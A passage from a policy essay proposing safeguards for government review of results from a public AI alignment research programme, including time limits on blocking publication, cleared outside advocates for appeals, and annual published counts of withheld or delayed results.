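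Time limits matter most when whoever decides gains from waiting. A security agency that must act within 30 days to stop a paper will review it sooner than one that can block it by not responding. Each extension could require a new written reason and a more senior signature. The annual review in the equities process is too slow for a training method that competitors may find within months. A fixed limit will sometimes allow a result to be released too early, but the government could still classify the few results whose early release would be disastrous.

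An appeal needs someone who can see the restricted material and has no stake in keeping it secret. Outsiders can challenge a restriction under Navaie's rules, but they would have to argue from a log entry that leaves out the content. The US court that approves secret surveillance has had a partial solution since 2015, when it gained the power to appoint security-cleared outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties. A public alignment programme could similarly keep a few cleared scientists on retainer to make the best case for release, provided they come from outside the agency that wants secrecy.

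The programme should also publish an annual count of results reviewed, released, delayed and withheld, with the typical length of a delay. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a report that a programme withheld three results out of 60, but if the figure rose to 20 the next year, legislators would have a reason to ask questions. In a small programme the count might identify a particular team, so several funders could combine their figures. The count would mean little if officials could telephone a researcher and suggest a delay, so any request to wait, however friendly, would have to be in writing and appear in the total.
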